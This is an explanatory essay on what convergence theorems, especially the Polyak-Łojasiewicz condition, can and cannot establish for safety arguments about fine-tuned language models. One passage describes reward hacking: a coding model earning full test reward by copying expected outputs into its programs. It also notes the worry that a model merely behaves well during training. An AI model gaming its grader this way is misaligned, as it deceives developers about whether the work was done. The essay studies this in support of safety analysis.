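# How much assurance convergence theorems give about fine-tuning outcomes

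## What a convergence theorem claims and what a safety argument takes from it

A convergence theorem in machine learning is a proof that a training algorithm, under stated conditions, approaches a minimum or a stationary point of a loss function. The loss function measures how badly a model does on its training data. A stationary point is a setting of the model's parameters where the loss has zero slope in every direction; it may be a minimum, a maximum or a saddle. Researchers have proved such theorems for many training procedures, including several forms of fine-tuning, which is the further training of a trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset or with a chosen reward. Companies fine-tune language models to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests and carry out long tasks, so a model's safety depends a good deal on how its fine-tuning turned out.

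This gives convergence theorems a possible place in a safety case, which is a structured argument, with stated claims and evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) present what they describe as the first such sketch whose central evidence is theory about training rather than test results. They argue from the claim that training has reached an approximate equilibrium to the claim that the deployed system cannot cause unacceptable outcomes. A convergence theorem is relevant to the first of these claims. How much of the argument it can support depends on exactly what it proves, and the basic proof is short enough to go through in full.

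### Loss, gradient descent and the two conditions

Write θ for the list of a model's parameters and L(θ) for its loss. For a language model the usual loss comes from the probability that the model gave to each next word of the training text: take minus the logarithm of that probability and average over the text. The gradient ∇L(θ) is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient descent repeatedly takes a small step the other way:

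θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

The step size is η. In fine-tuning, θ₀ is the weights of the already trained model, whereas ordinary training starts from random numbers.

No algorithm of this kind can find the minimum of an arbitrary loss in reasonable time. In *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I*, Carmon, Duchi and colleagues (2017) recall a classical result of Nemirovski and Yudin. If all we know about a loss is that its gradient changes at a bounded rate, the worst-case number of evaluations needed to get within ε of the minimum grows at least as fast as (1/ε)ᵈ, where d is the number of parameters. With a thousand parameters and ε = 0.1, that is on the order of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Every theorem about reaching a minimum therefore has to restrict the losses it covers, and the theorems most often discussed for neural networks do so with two conditions.

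Smoothness bounds how fast the gradient changes. A loss is β-smooth if ‖∇L(θ) − ∇L(θ′)‖ ≤ β‖θ − θ′‖ for all θ and θ′, where the double bars stand for length. (Many papers write L for this constant; β avoids a clash with the loss.) For a function of one variable this keeps the second derivative between −β and β. It follows that the loss never rises above a certain parabola drawn at the current point:

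L(θ′) ≤ L(θ) + ∇L(θ)·(θ′ − θ) + (β/2)‖θ′ − θ‖²

The Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, or PL condition, bounds the gradient from below. Let L* be the lowest value of the loss. The condition requires a number μ greater than 0, the PL constant, such that

½‖∇L(θ)‖² ≥ μ(L(θ) − L*)

So the slope has to be steep wherever the loss is well above its minimum. At a stationary point the left side is zero, so L(θ) = L* and the point is a global minimum. The function x² satisfies the condition with μ = 2. The condition does not require convexity, the bowl shape that most classical theory relies on. *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition* (Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt, 2016) gives the wavy curve x² + 3 sin²x as an example, with μ = 1/32. Polyak and Łojasiewicz each published the condition in 1963, and the 2016 paper gave it its present name and much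 of its popularity. Some papers leave out the ½, which doubles the constant for the same loss, so values of μ from different papers may not be directly comparable.

### The proof, and what the rate means in steps

Take a step of size 1/β and put it into the parabola bound. The linear term contributes −(1/β)‖∇L(θₜ)‖² and the quadratic term gives back half of that, which leaves

L(θₜ₊₁) ≤ L(θₜ) − (1/2β)‖∇L(θₜ)‖²

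The PL condition says that ‖∇L(θₜ)‖² is at least 2μ(L(θₜ) − L*). Substitute this and subtract L* from both sides:

L(θₜ₊₁) − L* ≤ (1 − μ/β)(L(θₜ) − L*)

Each step removes at least the fraction μ/β of what remains, and after t steps

L(θₜ) − L* ≤ (1 − μ/β)ᵗ (L(θ₀) − L*)

Optimisation researchers call this linear convergence because the logarithm of the gap falls along a straight line. In *On skip connections and normalisation layers in deep optimisation*, MacDonald, Valmadre and colleagues (2022) explain that smoothness controls whether a step of a given size is sure to lower the loss, and the PL constant determines by how much.

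Suppose β = 100 and μ = 0.1. Each step multiplies the gap by at most 0.999, so about 6,900 steps are enough to shrink it a thousandfold. With μ = 0.0001, the same guarantee takes 6.9 million steps. In *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper*, a retrospective on their work, Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2026) recall Francis Bach objecting at a 2015 workshop that μ can be so small that, for any reasonable number of steps, the "fast" linear rate is slower than the rate that convexity alone would give. Even in ordinary least-squares regression, μ can come arbitrarily close to zero. A theorem that guarantees a positive μ without giving its value therefore puts no limit on training time.

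The proof uses the two inequalities only at points that the run visits and on the steps between them, so they need to hold only in a region that contains the run. The PL condition cannot hold globally for standard neural networks because they have stationary points that are not minima, which Karimi and colleagues list among the criticisms of their paper. Theorems about networks, such as those for very wide ones, therefore use a local PL condition, which has to hold only in a region such as a ball around the starting point. In the version that MacDonald and colleagues state, the whole path of gradient descent must stay inside the region, which requires a separate proof, and the loss approaches the lowest value in that region, which may be above L*.

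*Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* (Liu, Zhu and Belkin, 2021) closes both gaps with a stronger requirement. It replaces L* with zero in the condition and shows that if the condition holds in a ball with a radius of order 1/μ around the starting point, then the ball contains a point of zero loss and gradient descent converges to such a point. The drawback is that the condition must hold over a larger ball when μ is smaller.

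### The weaker theorem

Many convergence theorems do without the PL condition. Smoothness by itself still gives the inequality in which each step lowers the loss by at least (1/2β)‖∇L(θₜ)‖². The total decrease over a run cannot exceed L(θ₀) − L*, so the gradients cannot all stay large. Adding up N steps gives, as in Chewi (2026), in *Lectures on Optimization*,

smallest ‖∇L(θₜ)‖ over the N steps ≤ √(2β(L(θ₀) − L*)/N)

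With β = 100 and a starting gap of 1, gradient descent needs at most two million steps to reach a point where the gradient has length 0.01 or less. That point may come in the middle of the run, because the bound applies to the smallest gradient along the way, which may not be the last one.

A developer learns little from this. Carmon and colleagues write that for a general smooth loss a near-stationary point is "certainly insufficient for any type of optimality". The model may be on a plateau or near a saddle, with a loss far above the minimum. If the PL condition also held with μ = 0.1, a gradient of length 0.01 would put the loss within 0.0005 of L*. Without the PL condition, the same gradient is compatible with any loss. Authors describe both kinds of result as convergence, so a reader has to check whether a theorem's conclusion bounds the gap L(θ) − L* or only the gradient.

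### An example with two parameters

The loss f(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)² shows most of this on a small scale. It is the loss of a network that multiplies its input by a weight b and then by a weight a, trained on one example with input 1 and target 1. *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks* (Min, Tarmoun and colleagues, 2021) uses this loss, with a general target, as a simple first case before analyzing larger linear networks.

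The slopes are (ab − 1)b in the direction of a and (ab − 1)a in the direction of b. Squaring, adding and halving gives

½‖∇f‖² = ½(ab − 1)²(a² + b²) = (a² + b²) f

The minimum of f is zero, so the PL condition holds with constant μ wherever a² + b² ≥ μ, that is, on or outside the circle of radius √μ around the origin. At the origin it fails for every μ, because the gradient is zero but the loss is ½. Smoothness also holds only locally, because the second derivatives include a² and b², which grow without limit.

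The origin is a saddle point where a run can end. From (1, −1), where the loss is 2, gradient descent with small steps follows the diagonal b = −a towards the origin and settles at a loss of ½. The stationary-point theorem holds for this run. A run from (1, −0.99) escapes. Under gradient flow, the idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, its path bends away near the origin and goes on to zero loss. On the way, a² + b² drops to about 0.02, so the constant that governs the speed of a run depends on its path.

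Two runs of gradient flow, started at (2, 0.1) and (0.1, 2), get the same guarantee from the theorem but end at different points. Both starts have loss 0.32 and a² + b² = 4.01. Since a² + b² only grows from there, the PL condition holds with μ = 4 along both paths. Under gradient flow, a² and b² change at the same rate, 2ab(1 − ab), so a² − b² stays constant. For the start at (2, 0.1), this difference is 3.99, and the only point with positive a and b that has this difference and satisfies ab = 1 is near (2.06, 0.49). By symmetry, the other run ends near (0.49, 2.06).

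The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) explains that conserved quantities of this kind label training paths and help describe which minimum each path reaches. The conservation is exact only for gradient flow, and *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2025) states the same restriction for its version of the result. In this example, ordinary gradient descent multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²(1 − ab)² at each step. With η = 0.1, the first run ends near (2.05, 0.49), so a² − b² changes only slightly.

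### Which minimum

In the two-weight network, the difference between the end points is harmless because ab = 1 at both, so the network computes the same function. The difference matters in the general case that Min and colleagues study, where the inputs have more dimensions than the training examples span and infinitely many solutions reach the lowest loss. The first-layer weights that act on the directions the training examples don't span receive no gradient. They keep their starting values throughout training, and they affect the output whenever a new input has a component in one of those directions. In a fine-tuned model of this linear kind, the starting values would be left over from the earlier training.

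A PL theorem leaves all this undecided, because the PL condition is too weak to make the minimiser unique (*Mathematics of Data Science*, 2026). Belkin (2021) likewise explains in *Fit without fear* that over-parameterised models, which have enough parameters to fit every training target exactly, have whole surfaces of solutions that fit the data equally well. Only some of these solutions do well on new data, and the details of the optimisation process determine which one training finds.

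For safety, the relevant difference between minima is how the model behaves. An intended optimum is a minimum of the training objective at which the model behaves as its developers meant. A degenerate solution is a model that satisfies the training objective without the intended behaviour, for example by exploiting its grader. Suppose a coding model's reward is the share of tests that its programs pass. A model that writes correct programs gets full reward, and so does one that finds the expected outputs and copies them into its programs. Real training runs can produce the second kind of model. L(θ) − L* is zero for both.

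*Mathematics of Data Science* notes that a constant function trivially satisfies the PL condition. A grader that gave every answer full marks would produce a constant loss, so every model would be a global minimum from the first step, and the theorem would hold for any value of μ.

(Optimisation researchers also use the word "degenerate" for a critical point with a singular Hessian, meaning that the matrix of second derivatives is flat in some direction. That is another matter. Every zero-loss point of the two-weight example is degenerate in their sense, since the loss is flat along the curve ab = 1, and the PL condition holds there all the same. Rebjock and Boumal (2023), in *Fast convergence to non-isolated minima*, prove that near a minimum of a twice continuously differentiable function the condition is equivalent to the Morse-Bott property, under which the only flat directions are those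 that run along the set of minima.)

### Five links from theorem to safety claim

An argument that a fine-tuned model is safe because its training provably converges needs five things to be true:

1. The conditions hold: the loss is smooth and PL, with known constants, wherever the run goes.
2. The algorithm matches: the developers trained with the procedure and step sizes that the theorem covers.
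3. The loss is minimised: the run lasted long enough to bring it close to L*.
4. The minimum is the intended one.
5. The behaviour carries over to deployment.

The theorem proves that the algorithm minimises the loss if certain conditions hold. It doesn't prove that those conditions hold, and its statement doesn't refer to the intended behaviour or to deployment.

Establishing the conditions is difficult because nobody has a simple general test for PL. Karimi and colleagues point out that the sum of two PL functions need not be PL. In fine-tuning, developers often add to the task loss a penalty for moving away from the original model. Proving that the loss and the penalty are each PL would not prove that their sum is.

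A seemingly minor difference between the algorithm a theorem covers and the one developers run can change the guarantee a great deal. Developers use stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a relative of it, which estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time. Bassily, Belkin and Ma (2018), in *On exponential convergence of SGD in non-convex over-parametrized learning*, prove a linear rate for SGD under the PL condition, assuming also that the model can fit every training example exactly. With β = 100 and μ = 0.1 as before, one example per step, and each example's loss also 100-smooth, the step size falls from 0.01 for full gradient descent to 0.00002 for SGD. The bound for a thousandfold reduction rises from 6,900 steps to about 3.5 million, though each step takes far less computation. If the model cannot fit every example, the 2016 analysis by Karimi and colleagues shows that SGD with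 a constant step size is guaranteed a linear decrease only down to a floor proportional to the step size.

When L* is known to be zero, a developer can see from the training log how far the loss is from its minimum, so the theorem adds little beyond a forecast. It would add more where the best possible value is unknown, as it usually is for a reward. Buhl and colleagues face that problem in their sketch, which trains two copies of a model to debate each other before a judge. They propose to show that training has settled by observing diminishing returns, but list as an open objection that stochastic gradient descent might be stuck in a local minimum. They have no good evidence against this and suggest that learning theory might supply some. A proven PL condition would help, since it would rule out stationary points that are not global minima. The condition would first need adapting, because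 debate training seeks the equilibrium of a two-player game rather than the minimum of a single loss.

Buhl and colleagues argue for the two remaining links on other grounds. To argue that the equilibrium is the intended one, they rely on an analysis of the debate game, which has to show that a system in equilibrium gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases. For deployment, they rely on continued training, which keeps the system under the same pressure towards correct answers while in use, and on a setting in which a few errors cannot do serious harm. They write that this part of the argument fails if a few errors could do serious harm, and that a developer would then need guarantees that the model was not merely behaving well during training.

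## Which networks provably satisfy the PL condition

A PL theorem applies to a network only if the network's loss satisfies the PL condition at every point the training run reaches. Researchers have proved this for several families of networks. Most of the proofs show that the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel, a matrix built from the gradients of the network's outputs, stays above zero.

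### From the tangent kernel to a PL constant

Suppose a network gives one number for each of n training examples. Write F(θ) for the list of these outputs, y for the list of targets and r = F(θ) − y for the residuals, so that the squared loss is L(θ) = ½‖r‖². Let J be the matrix of slopes, with one row for each output and one column for each parameter. The chain rule gives ∇L(θ) = Jᵀr, and therefore

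‖∇L(θ)‖² = rᵀKr, where K = JJᵀ

K is the tangent kernel. Its entry in row i and column j is the inner product of the gradients of outputs i and j, which measures how far a small training step on example j moves the output on example i. If λ is the smallest eigenvalue of K, then rᵀKr is at least λ‖r‖². Since ‖r‖² = 2L(θ), this gives

½‖∇L(θ)‖² ≥ λL(θ)

This is the PL condition with μ = λ and L* = 0. In the two-weight network of the previous section, K is the single number a² + b², the same constant the direct calculation gave.

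The smallest eigenvalue of K is close to zero when two training examples have nearly the same output gradient. Suppose there are only two examples, both gradients have length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is c. The eigenvalues of K are then 1 + c and 1 − c. Two nearly identical inputs might have c = 0.999, so the smallest eigenvalue would be 0.001. Training then moves both outputs in the same direction quickly but changes the difference between them very slowly, so the small eigenvalue slows training only when the two residuals differ.

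K's smallest eigenvalue can be positive only if the network has at least as many parameters as outputs, because the rank of JJᵀ is at most the number of parameters. For networks with more parameters than outputs, Liu and colleagues argue by counting dimensions that the parameter settings where K is singular should form a set of measure zero. They illustrate this by treating J as a random Gaussian matrix. With p parameters and n outputs, the expected logarithm of the ratio between K's largest and smallest eigenvalues is then below 2 log(p/(p − n + 1)) + 5. For twice as many parameters as outputs, that bound is about 6.4, which corresponds to a ratio of roughly 600. The entries of J in a real network are not random, so this calculation is a reason to expect K to be well conditioned but does not prove it for any particular model.

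### Very wide networks

The eigenvalue has to stay positive throughout a region, and K changes as the parameters move. How much it changes depends on the second derivatives of the outputs. If these are small, the output gradients hardly turn, and neither does the kernel. Liu and colleagues make this exact. Let λ₀ be the smallest eigenvalue at the starting point, and let Λ bound how fast the list of outputs can change as the parameters move. The smallest eigenvalue stays above μ in the whole ball of radius R if the second-derivative matrix of every output has norm at most

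(λ₀ − μ)/(2Λ√n R)

In a randomly initialised network with a linear output layer, this norm shrinks like 1/√m, where m is the number of neurons in the narrowest hidden layer. Enough width therefore brings it under the limit. The resulting theorem covers networks with h hidden layers, twice-differentiable activation functions, weights drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution and λ₀ above zero. For any μ between 0 and λ₀, the squared loss is PL with constant μ in the ball, with high probability, once the width is at least of order

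n R⁶ʰ⁺² / (λ₀ − μ)²

up to logarithmic factors. Convergence to zero loss requires a ball with R of order 1/μ, so the width has to be of order n/(μ⁶ʰ⁺²(λ₀ − μ)²).

The exponents make the required width very large. If μ is half of λ₀, the width for two hidden layers grows as 1/λ₀¹⁶, so halving λ₀ multiplies it by 65,536. For ten hidden layers, the factor is 2⁶⁴, or about 2 × 10¹⁹. The version for SGD requires even greater width because the radius of the ball also grows in proportion to 1/δ, where δ is the accepted probability of failure. Lowering δ from 10% to 1% makes the radius ten times as large, which multiplies the width for two hidden layers by 10¹⁴. These widths come from a worst-case argument, and far narrower networks train well. Liu and colleagues call the near-constant kernel a "powerful, if somewhat crude" tool. But a developer cannot cite the theorem for a network of ordinary width.

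Fine-tuning also breaks the assumption about the starting point, since it begins from trained weights rather than Gaussian noise. The bound on the second derivatives applies around any starting point where λ₀ is positive, including a trained model's weights, but someone then has to establish λ₀ and bound the second derivatives for that model without the random initialization that lets theorists do this on paper.

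Relying on extreme width has another drawback. In the regime where the kernel stays nearly fixed, each weight moves by only about 1/√m during training. *A Local Polyak-Łojasiewicz and Descent Lemma of Gradient Descent* (Xu, Min and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that networks in this regime cannot learn new features and perform substantially worse. A proof that assumes this regime may therefore not describe the kind of training that makes a network useful.

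The PL condition can also hold when the kernel is not nearly constant. Liu and colleagues prove that if the network passes its outputs through a further function whose slope is always at least ρ, the kernel may vary a good deal, but the PL condition still holds with constant μρ². The slope of a sigmoid, which squeezes outputs into the range from 0 to 1, tends to zero as the output approaches either end, so a network with a sigmoid output keeps a useful constant only while its outputs stay away from 0 and 1.

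### Networks of fixed width

Chatterjee (2022), in *Convergence of gradient descent for deep neural networks*, gives a criterion that does not mention width at all. Let α be the smallest value of ‖∇L(θ)‖²/L(θ) in a ball of radius r around the starting point θ₀, leaving out points of zero loss. In the notation used here, α is 2μ. If

4L(θ₀) < r²α

then the ball contains a point of zero loss, and gradient descent with small enough steps converges to such a point at a linear rate.

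The reason is easiest to see for gradient flow, where √L falls by at least √α/2 for each unit of distance travelled. Since √L cannot go below zero, the whole path is at most 2√(L(θ₀)/α) long. The criterion requires this length to be less than r, so the flow cannot reach the edge of the ball. This argument needs a radius of order 1/√μ, whereas Liu and colleagues' theorem needs one of order 1/μ. With a starting loss of 1 and μ = 0.0001, a radius of about 141 is enough, compared with one on the order of 10,000.

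The criterion is cautious and can fail for runs that succeed, as the two-weight network shows. At the start (2, 0.1), the loss is 0.32, and α is about 2.01 in a ball of radius 1. Since 4 × 0.32 = 1.28 is less than 2.01, the criterion guarantees that this run reaches zero loss. No radius satisfies the criterion at (1, −1), which is correct because that run ends at the saddle. But no radius satisfies it at (1, −0.99) either, even though that run reaches zero loss.

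Chatterjee shows that the criterion holds for networks of any fixed depth and width with smooth, strictly increasing activation functions and squared loss. The training inputs must be linearly independent, so there can be no more examples than input dimensions. The proof also requires starting weights that are zero in the first layer, positive in the middle layers and large in the last. Because of the positive weights, contributions from different paths through the network cannot cancel, which keeps the kernel's smallest eigenvalue above zero.

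Chatterjee proves only that training from an ordinary random start converges with positive probability, and warns that this probability can be very small. The network in Chatterjee's experiments has two hidden layers of five neurons, and the guarantee requires all 30 weights after the first layer to lie between 2M and 3M for some M of at least 1. Under the standard Gaussian initialisation, these weights have a standard deviation of about 0.45, so the probability that they all meet this condition is below 10⁻¹⁶⁰. This probability is only a lower bound on the chance of convergence, which is surely far higher. In the experiments, the loss decreased linearly and steadily from the prescribed start, but did not consistently reach zero within 4,000 steps from ordinary Gaussian starts. Chatterjee states that the paper offers no guarantee when examples far outnumber input dimensions, which is the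 usual situation.

An and Lu (2025), in *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent under a Local Łojasiewicz Condition*, extend the criterion to SGD. Random steps could carry a run out of the ball, so they also assume that the loss is bounded away from zero near the edge and that the variance of the gradient noise is proportional to the loss. For any δ, SGD then stays in the ball and converges to zero loss with probability at least 1 − δ if the starting loss is small enough. Such noise is natural when the model can fit every example, because every example's gradient, and therefore the noise, vanishes at zero loss. The result can fail if the noise is merely bounded, and An and Lu construct an example with shrinking step sizes in which the run leaves the ball with probability one. Their theorem therefore gives no assurance for a fine-tuning dataset with contradictory labels, where noise persists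 at the minimum.

Xu and colleagues study two-layer linear networks, which multiply their input by one weight matrix and then by another. As in the two-weight example, no positive PL constant and no finite smoothness constant hold over the whole parameter space, but both exist along the path of gradient descent. The PL constant at each step is that of the underlying one-matrix problem times a factor that depends on the current weights. They prove that this factor stays above a positive bound if the starting weights meet a certain condition. For weights drawn independently from a continuous distribution, it is enough for the hidden layer to have at least as many neurons as the inputs and outputs combined, which is a much weaker requirement than the widths above. The smoothness bound improves as the loss falls, so the step size can grow during training. However, these networks can compute only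 linear functions.

### A transformer result

Language models are transformers. Their central operation, attention, lets each position in a text use information from the others. Cai and Cao (2026), in *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training*, prove PL inequalities for a much simpler transformer with one linear attention layer. Each prompt contains data points that follow a linear rule, and the model estimates the rule's coefficients over several steps. In the first stage of training, the model imitates a teacher that runs gradient descent on the data points. In the second, the model works from its own intermediate answers, and the loss compares them with the true coefficients.

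In both stages, Cai and Cao first find a PL inequality in terms of combinations of the weights, such as products of two weights. They then have to convert it into an inequality for the weights themselves, because training adjusts the weights. In the first stage, this conversion works only after an initial period, so the PL condition is not available at the start of training. After that period, the loss falls exponentially.

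In the second stage, the guaranteed PL constant shrinks as training goes on, eventually in proportion to one over the elapsed time. The PL condition holds throughout this stage, but with such a constant the gap falls only as a power of time, not at a linear rate. Each tenfold reduction in the gap therefore multiplies the total training time by a fixed factor instead of adding a fixed amount.

The second stage resembles fine-tuning because it continues from a trained model. When Cai and Cao skipped the first stage and trained from random weights, the gradients consistently became infinite or undefined. They warn, however, that the resemblance to real pretraining and post-training serves only as motivation for their work. Their proof omits the softmax function used in ordinary attention, assumes an unlimited supply of prompts, analyzes gradient flow, sets most weights to zero at the start and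 keeps one block of weights frozen.

### Where the condition fails

Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, prove that adding neurons can make the PL condition fail. They study a student network that learns to copy a teacher network. Each is a sum of ReLU neurons, which output max(0, w·x) for an input x and a weight vector w. The teacher's weight vectors are perpendicular and of length 1, and the loss is the average squared error over Gaussian inputs. If the student has as many neurons as the teacher, the loss is strongly convex near every global minimum, which implies PL there. If the student has one or more extra neurons, PL fails in every neighbourhood of every global minimum where the loss is differentiable.

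A rough calculation shows why. With a surplus neuron, two student neurons must together reproduce one teacher neuron, and their weight vectors point the same way. If one vector moves sideways by a small amount s and the other moves by the same amount in the opposite direction, their sum is unchanged, so the student still matches the teacher except on a thin wedge of inputs where only one of the two neurons is active. The wedge has a probability of order s, and the error on it is also of order s, so the loss is of order s³. The gradient is of order s², so its square is of order s⁴. The ratio of squared gradient to loss is therefore of order s, and it falls to zero as the point approaches the minimum.

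This is consistent with the results for wide networks. The student here has more neurons than the teacher, but the loss averages over infinitely many inputs, so no finite network has as many parameters as outputs and the kernel argument does not apply. On a finite training set, the wedge contains no training inputs once s is small enough, so the example no longer works.

The larger student can be easier to train even though PL fails for it. In earlier experiments that Safran and colleagues describe, gradient descent tended to get stuck in poor local minima when student and teacher were equally large. For students of up to 20 neurons, it got stuck much less often with one extra neuron and never with two. The 2020 paper offers an explanation. It proves that splitting a suitable neuron in two turns a poor local minimum into a saddle point, under a condition on the neurons' lengths. It also shows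 that the directions in which the landscape near a global minimum is badly behaved are rare. PL failed for the students that trained best, so its absence is weak evidence that a run will go wrong.

ReLU networks of every size still have poor local minima. If the biases in the last hidden layer are negative enough, its neurons output zero on all training inputs. If the output bias also equals the average target, small changes to the hidden weights have no effect, and any change to the output bias raises the squared loss. The network is then at a local minimum where it gives the same output for every training input. Unless all the targets are equal, other parameters give a lower loss, so PL cannot hold over the whole parameter space.

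Do, Hannibal and Jentzen (2025), in *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning*, use neurons that are inactive in this way to prove a result about SGD, Adam (the adaptive optimiser common in language-model training) and several related methods. For ReLU networks with squared loss and random initial weights, the probability that training fails to reach the global minimum tends to 1 as the networks grow. Some neurons in the first layer start out inactive on every input. Their gradient is exactly zero, so no optimiser that relies on gradients reactivates them. For a single input between 0 and 1, with a Gaussian weight and bias of equal variance, a neuron starts out inactive with probability 3/8. Do and colleagues show that a network with at least three such neurons cannot reach the lowest loss that the full network could reach.

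The theorem assumes that the lowest possible loss is above zero, meaning that no setting of the weights fits the data exactly. As networks get wider, the dataset has to grow too for this to hold, because a wide enough ReLU network can fit any finite set of distinct inputs. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the case studied by Liu and colleagues, who need an exact fit. It also doesn't quantify how far the final loss is from the minimum. A wide network that loses a share of its neurons may end up with a loss barely above the minimum. Do and colleagues stress that training may still succeed by reaching good points that are not optimal, and they cite other proofs of this in particular settings. The practical consequence for developers is limited. They need special support to claim that training reached the exact global minimum of a large ReLU network, but the theorem doesn't conflict with a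 claim that it reached a low loss.

### The trouble with cross-entropy

Nearly all the positive results above concern squared loss, or a loss that reaches its minimum at some finite setting of the weights. Language models usually train on cross-entropy, the log-probability loss introduced earlier. The model computes a score, called a logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities. The correct token's probability stays below 1 however large its logit becomes, so the loss can approach zero but never reach it.

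With only two possible tokens, the loss is log(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the correct logit minus the other. For large z, both the loss and its slope are close to e⁻ᶻ in size, so half the squared slope divided by the loss is about ½e⁻ᶻ, or half the loss. This ratio is about 0.005 at a loss of 0.01 and 0.00005 at a loss of 0.0001. It approaches zero as z grows, so no positive μ satisfies the PL condition for all z. Gradient flow on z lowers the loss roughly in inverse proportion to training time, so each tenfold reduction takes about nine times as long as all the training before it.

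In a network, the tangent kernel still relates the gradient with respect to the logits to the gradient with respect to the parameters. A well-conditioned kernel does not remove the problem, because it multiplies a factor that goes to zero. Chatterjee's criterion cannot hold at any starting point, because the ball around that point would have to contain a point of zero loss, and cross-entropy is always positive when the logits are finite.

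In real text, the same passage often continues in different ways, so the lowest possible cross-entropy is above zero, but this alone does not make that value attainable. If some tokens never follow a passage in the training data, the best prediction gives them probability zero, which again requires infinite differences between logits. Whether a particular network can attain the lowest value on a given dataset also depends on what the network can represent.

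Theorists have two ways round this. One is to add a penalty on large weights, which keeps the minimum at a finite distance. The theorem of Xu and colleagues covers logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, with such a penalty, so its guarantee applies to the penalised loss. The other is to relax the condition. Liu and colleagues define a version that has to hold only where the loss is at least some ε, and prove that gradient descent reaches a loss below ε if this version holds in a large enough ball. Developers lose little by accepting this, because they stop training early anyway. But in the two-token example the constant is about ε/2 for small ε, and the guaranteed number of steps grows at least in proportion to 1/ε.

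### Counting outputs in a large model

Even with squared loss, the kernel argument runs into simple arithmetic for a language model. Consider a model with 8 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of 500 tokens each. As Liu and colleagues note, a model with several outputs per example has to satisfy one equation for each of them. Here that makes

1,000 × 500 × 128,000 = 6.4 × 10¹⁰

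outputs, eight times the number of parameters. The kernel is a square matrix with 6.4 × 10¹⁰ rows, and its rank is at most 8 × 10⁹. At least seven eighths of its eigenvalues are zero, including the smallest. The bound ½‖∇L‖² ≥ λL still holds, but with λ = 0 it gives no information.

The number of outputs equals the number of parameters at 62,500 tokens, or 125 examples of this length, so all but the smallest fine-tuning datasets have more outputs than parameters. With LoRA, which trains only a low-rank correction to each weight matrix, there may be only about 20 million trainable parameters, which lowers that point to 156 tokens. Widening the model while keeping the dataset fixed would eventually give it at least as many parameters as outputs, which is how the theorems for very wide networks avoid the problem.

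The count is more favorable if the outputs are taken to be the log-probabilities of the correct token at each position. Cross-entropy depends only on these, and the dataset above has 500,000 positions, so a kernel built from them could have full rank in a model with 8 billion parameters. A proof using this kernel would still need a lower bound on its smallest eigenvalue throughout the run, and the kernel shrinks towards zero as the probabilities approach 1. The theorems on wide networks do not supply such a bound for a trained transformer.

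A loss can satisfy the PL condition even when the kernel has a zero eigenvalue. The eigenvalue bound covers the worst possible direction for the residuals, and the actual residuals may never point that way. For example, ordinary least-squares regression with more data points than coefficients has a singular kernel, yet its loss satisfies PL, with μ equal to the smallest nonzero eigenvalue. The same can happen when the training data contradict themselves. If a dataset contains one input twice, with targets 0 and 1, the kernel is singular and no model reaches zero loss, but every gradient step still moves the prediction towards ½, the best available answer. If k is the squared length of the output's gradient, the PL condition with the true L* holds with μ = 2k.

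Liu and colleagues prove a partial converse. Where the kernel is singular, their zero-loss version of the condition fails for some set of targets. A theorem meant to hold for every labelling of the data therefore needs the kernel's smallest eigenvalue to be positive. But a developer has only one dataset and one run to assess, and can estimate the ratio of ½‖∇L‖² to L − L* directly from measurements along the path, without computing the kernel.

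## Measuring the PL condition on a training run

The quantity to measure at each point of a run is the PL ratio,

ρ(θ) = ½‖∇L(θ)‖² / (L(θ) − L*)

The lowest ratio on a run is the largest μ for which the PL condition holds at every point measured.

### The procedure

1. Save checkpoints throughout the run, starting with the initial weights.
2. At each checkpoint, compute the loss and the gradient over the whole training set.
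3. Estimate L*.
4. Compute ρ at each checkpoint.
5. Repeat with several random seeds and report the lowest ratio of all.

Here are invented numbers for a run of gradient descent with step size 0.02. The model can fit every example and the loss is squared error, so L* is zero.

| Step | Loss | Gradient norm | PL ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.320 |
| 60 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
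| 160 | 0.200 | 0.280 | 0.196 |
| 360 | 0.050 | 0.120 | 0.144 |
| 780 | 0.004 | 0.036 | 0.162 |

At step 360, half the squared gradient norm is 0.0072. Dividing this by 0.05 gives 0.144, the lowest ratio in the table. If a second seed had a lowest ratio of 0.11, that would be the figure to report.

The convergence proof also works with a different ratio at each step. Balboni and Bacciu (2022) show in *An Empirical Verification of Wide Networks Theory* that with step size 1/β, the gap after t steps is at most the starting gap times the product of the factors 1 − ρ(θᵢ)/β. If β is 50 in the invented run, this product is about 0.06 after 780 steps, while using only the lowest ratio gives a bound of 0.105. The loss fell to 0.004, further than the proof guarantees, because the proof allows for the worst curvature that smoothness permits. Where the curvature along the path is much milder, a step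 lowers the loss by nearly η‖∇L‖², almost twice the guaranteed decrease.

If each step lowers the loss by about η‖∇L‖², it removes a fraction 2ηρ of the gap, so ρ can be calculated from the loss curve and the step size without measuring gradient norms. Between steps 160 and 360 the loss falls fourfold, or about 0.7% per step. Dividing that rate by 2η gives a ρ of 0.17, which lies between the two measured ratios. For full-batch gradient descent with small steps, then, the PL ratio adds little information to the loss curve, and its value for a given curve and step size depends almost entirely on the choice of L*.

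### Noise, regions and the choice of parameters

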